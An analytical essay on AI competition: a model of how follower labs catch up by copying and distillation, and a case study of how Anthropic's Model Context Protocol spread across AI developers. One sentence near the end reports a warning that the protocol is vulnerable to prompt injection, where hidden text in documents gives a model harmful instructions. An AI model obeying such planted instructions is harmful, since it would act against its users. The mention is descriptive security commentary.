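Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it copies a fixed share of whatever gap remains. If its own research adds *a* points a month, the share is δ and the gap is *G*, its progress each month is

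*a* + δ*G*.

In a hypothetical example (the numbers are not Gan's), the leader stops 8 points ahead. Each month, the follower gains 0.2 points from its own research and closes 10% of the gap by copying.

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap, points | Follower's progress, points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

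The first half of the gap takes about 5 months to close and the second half takes 11. The follower slows down because each point gained leaves less to copy, whereas a tipping cascade speeds up as it spreads. This negative feedback, like that of a strategic substitute, can't produce a jump.

In general, the follower needs ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The follower in the example takes 16 months, but would have taken 8 if it had kept its initial speed. Gan calibrates a more detailed version, in which compute keeps growing, to a six-month lag that takes 12 months to close. In that version, the follower copies at a rate of 10.6% of the gap a month, and 81% of its initial progress comes from copying. The lag and the time to close it are taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are not measurements.

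The simple version of the model may also explain why lags have stayed within a fairly narrow range even though the leaders have sped up. If the leader advances by *v* points a month, the gap settles at the level where the follower advances just as fast, and the lag is then (1 − *a*/*v*)/δ months. With δ at 10.6%, the lag is always below 9.4 months, however fast the leader moves. If the follower's own research adds 2 points a year and the leader speeds up from 6 to 14 points a year, the gap triples from about 3 points to 9, but the lag grows only from 6.3 months to 8.1. Most of the measured lags fit this, though δ was chosen to match a lag of six months.

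Copying might get easier as more developers have a capability, because there are more papers, outputs and experienced staff to learn from. R1's release probably had this effect. If δ doubled to 20% in the example, the follower would catch up in 11 months instead of 16, but its progress would still slow as the gap shrank. A true jump would require each new adopter to make copying easier by more than the shrinking gap makes it harder.

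Even when developers catch up smoothly, the change can look sudden to customers. If five followers are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 months behind the leader, and a model has to reach a certain level before it can write useful software, all five will pass that level within four months of one another.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, the LessWrong contributors tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is how the gap between US and Chinese models would change if US developers slowed down. That depends on how much of China's progress comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and how much comes from US sources, such as distilling US models and smuggled chips. In Gan's model, a leader that slows down loses some of its lead but can't be overtaken as long as it still advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone.

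Restricting access to a model makes distillation harder. If that halved δ from 10% to 5% in the example, the follower would need 22 months to catch up instead of 16. Developers therefore have a competitive reason, as well as a safety reason, to keep their strongest models from the public. This competitive reason is another common cause to consider when several developers restrict their releases.

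### The Model Context Protocol

A technical standard needs very little compute, and it can become more useful with every new user. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's database. A tool's owner builds one connector, called a server, and any AI product that supports the protocol can use it. Connecting 5 AI products to 1,000 tools would take 5,000 connectors if each pair were connected separately, but a shared standard reduces this to 1,000 servers, plus support in each of the 5 products.

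| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic launches the protocol |
| By 26 March 2025 | A Microsoft team has published a server for Playwright, its tool for controlling web browsers |
| 26 March 2025 | OpenAI adds support to its toolkit for building agents and promises it for ChatGPT |
| April 2025 | Google announces support for its Gemini models |
| December 2025 | Anthropic gives the protocol to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation |

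A log kept by the programmer Simon Willison lists the Microsoft server just before OpenAI's announcement. Which company adopted the protocol first depends on whether publishing a server counts as adoption, since a server makes one tool available to other companies' models but doesn't add the protocol to Microsoft's own AI products.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) called OpenAI's support for the protocol notable partly because Anthropic was its best-funded start-up rival. By December the protocol had more than 10,000 active public servers, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). A summary of Anthropic's announcement lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that supported it.

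Influence is easier to see in the spread of MCP than in that of safety frameworks or reasoning models. OpenAI openly adopted a rival's design, and Altman gave its popularity as the reason, writing that "people love MCP" (quoted in Dubach, *MCP vs A2A in 2026*). Several developers were building agents in early 2025 and needed a way to connect them to tools. This shared need explains why they wanted a standard, but not why they all chose Anthropic's.

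The feedback probably came from the programmers and software companies building servers, a much larger group than the AI developers. If the population in Xue and colleagues' model were the AI developers, the feedback would instead come from the share of them that had adopted. But few of OpenAI's large rivals had adopted when it joined, while Anthropic was already counting integrations in the thousands. A dozen developers can therefore experience global feedback from a population of thousands outside the industry.

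A sudden jump in adoption would depend on how strongly AI developers and tool makers respond to each other. Suppose that when developers serving another 1% of AI users support the protocol, another 0.5% of tool makers build a server for it, and that when another 1% of tool makers do so, developers serving another 3% of users add support. Each round of adoption is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times the size of the last, so adoption accelerates. If the second response is 1% instead of 3%, each round is half the size of the last and growth dies out. No public figures on the protocol seem to measure either response.

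In practice the growth would be less even, because a few companies serve most AI users. OpenAI's decision alone could greatly increase the number of users with access to the protocol, and this would look like a jump even if the multiplier were well below 1. Adding support also took little work and didn't require OpenAI to give up its own ways of connecting tools. A company with so little to lose might adopt a useful standard early, even without a critical mass of users. The dates fit Bass's model, in which imitation affects only the timing of adoption, about as well as they fit a threshold model. Comparing MCP with a slightly less attractive rival could help distinguish the two models, but A2A, which Dubach compares with MCP, isn't a close rival because it mainly coordinates agents with one another.

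The foundation came too late to explain the early adoption, but it may help keep developers committed, since they no longer have to rely on a standard that a competitor controls. Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each paid $350,000 for influence over the foundation's direction, according to The Stack. OpenAI also contributed its own format, AGENTS.md, which gives coding agents instructions about a project, according to the Linux Foundation (2025).

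Developers have also kept using the protocol despite its known flaws. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Willison warned that it was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text hidden in a document or web page gives a model harmful instructions. Dubach still lists weak credentials and incompatible versions among its practical risks. A safer replacement would start with no servers and have to compete with a protocol that has more than 10,000. Global feedback can in this way keep a standard in place after its original advantages have gone, although developers may simply think repairing the protocol is easier than replacing it.
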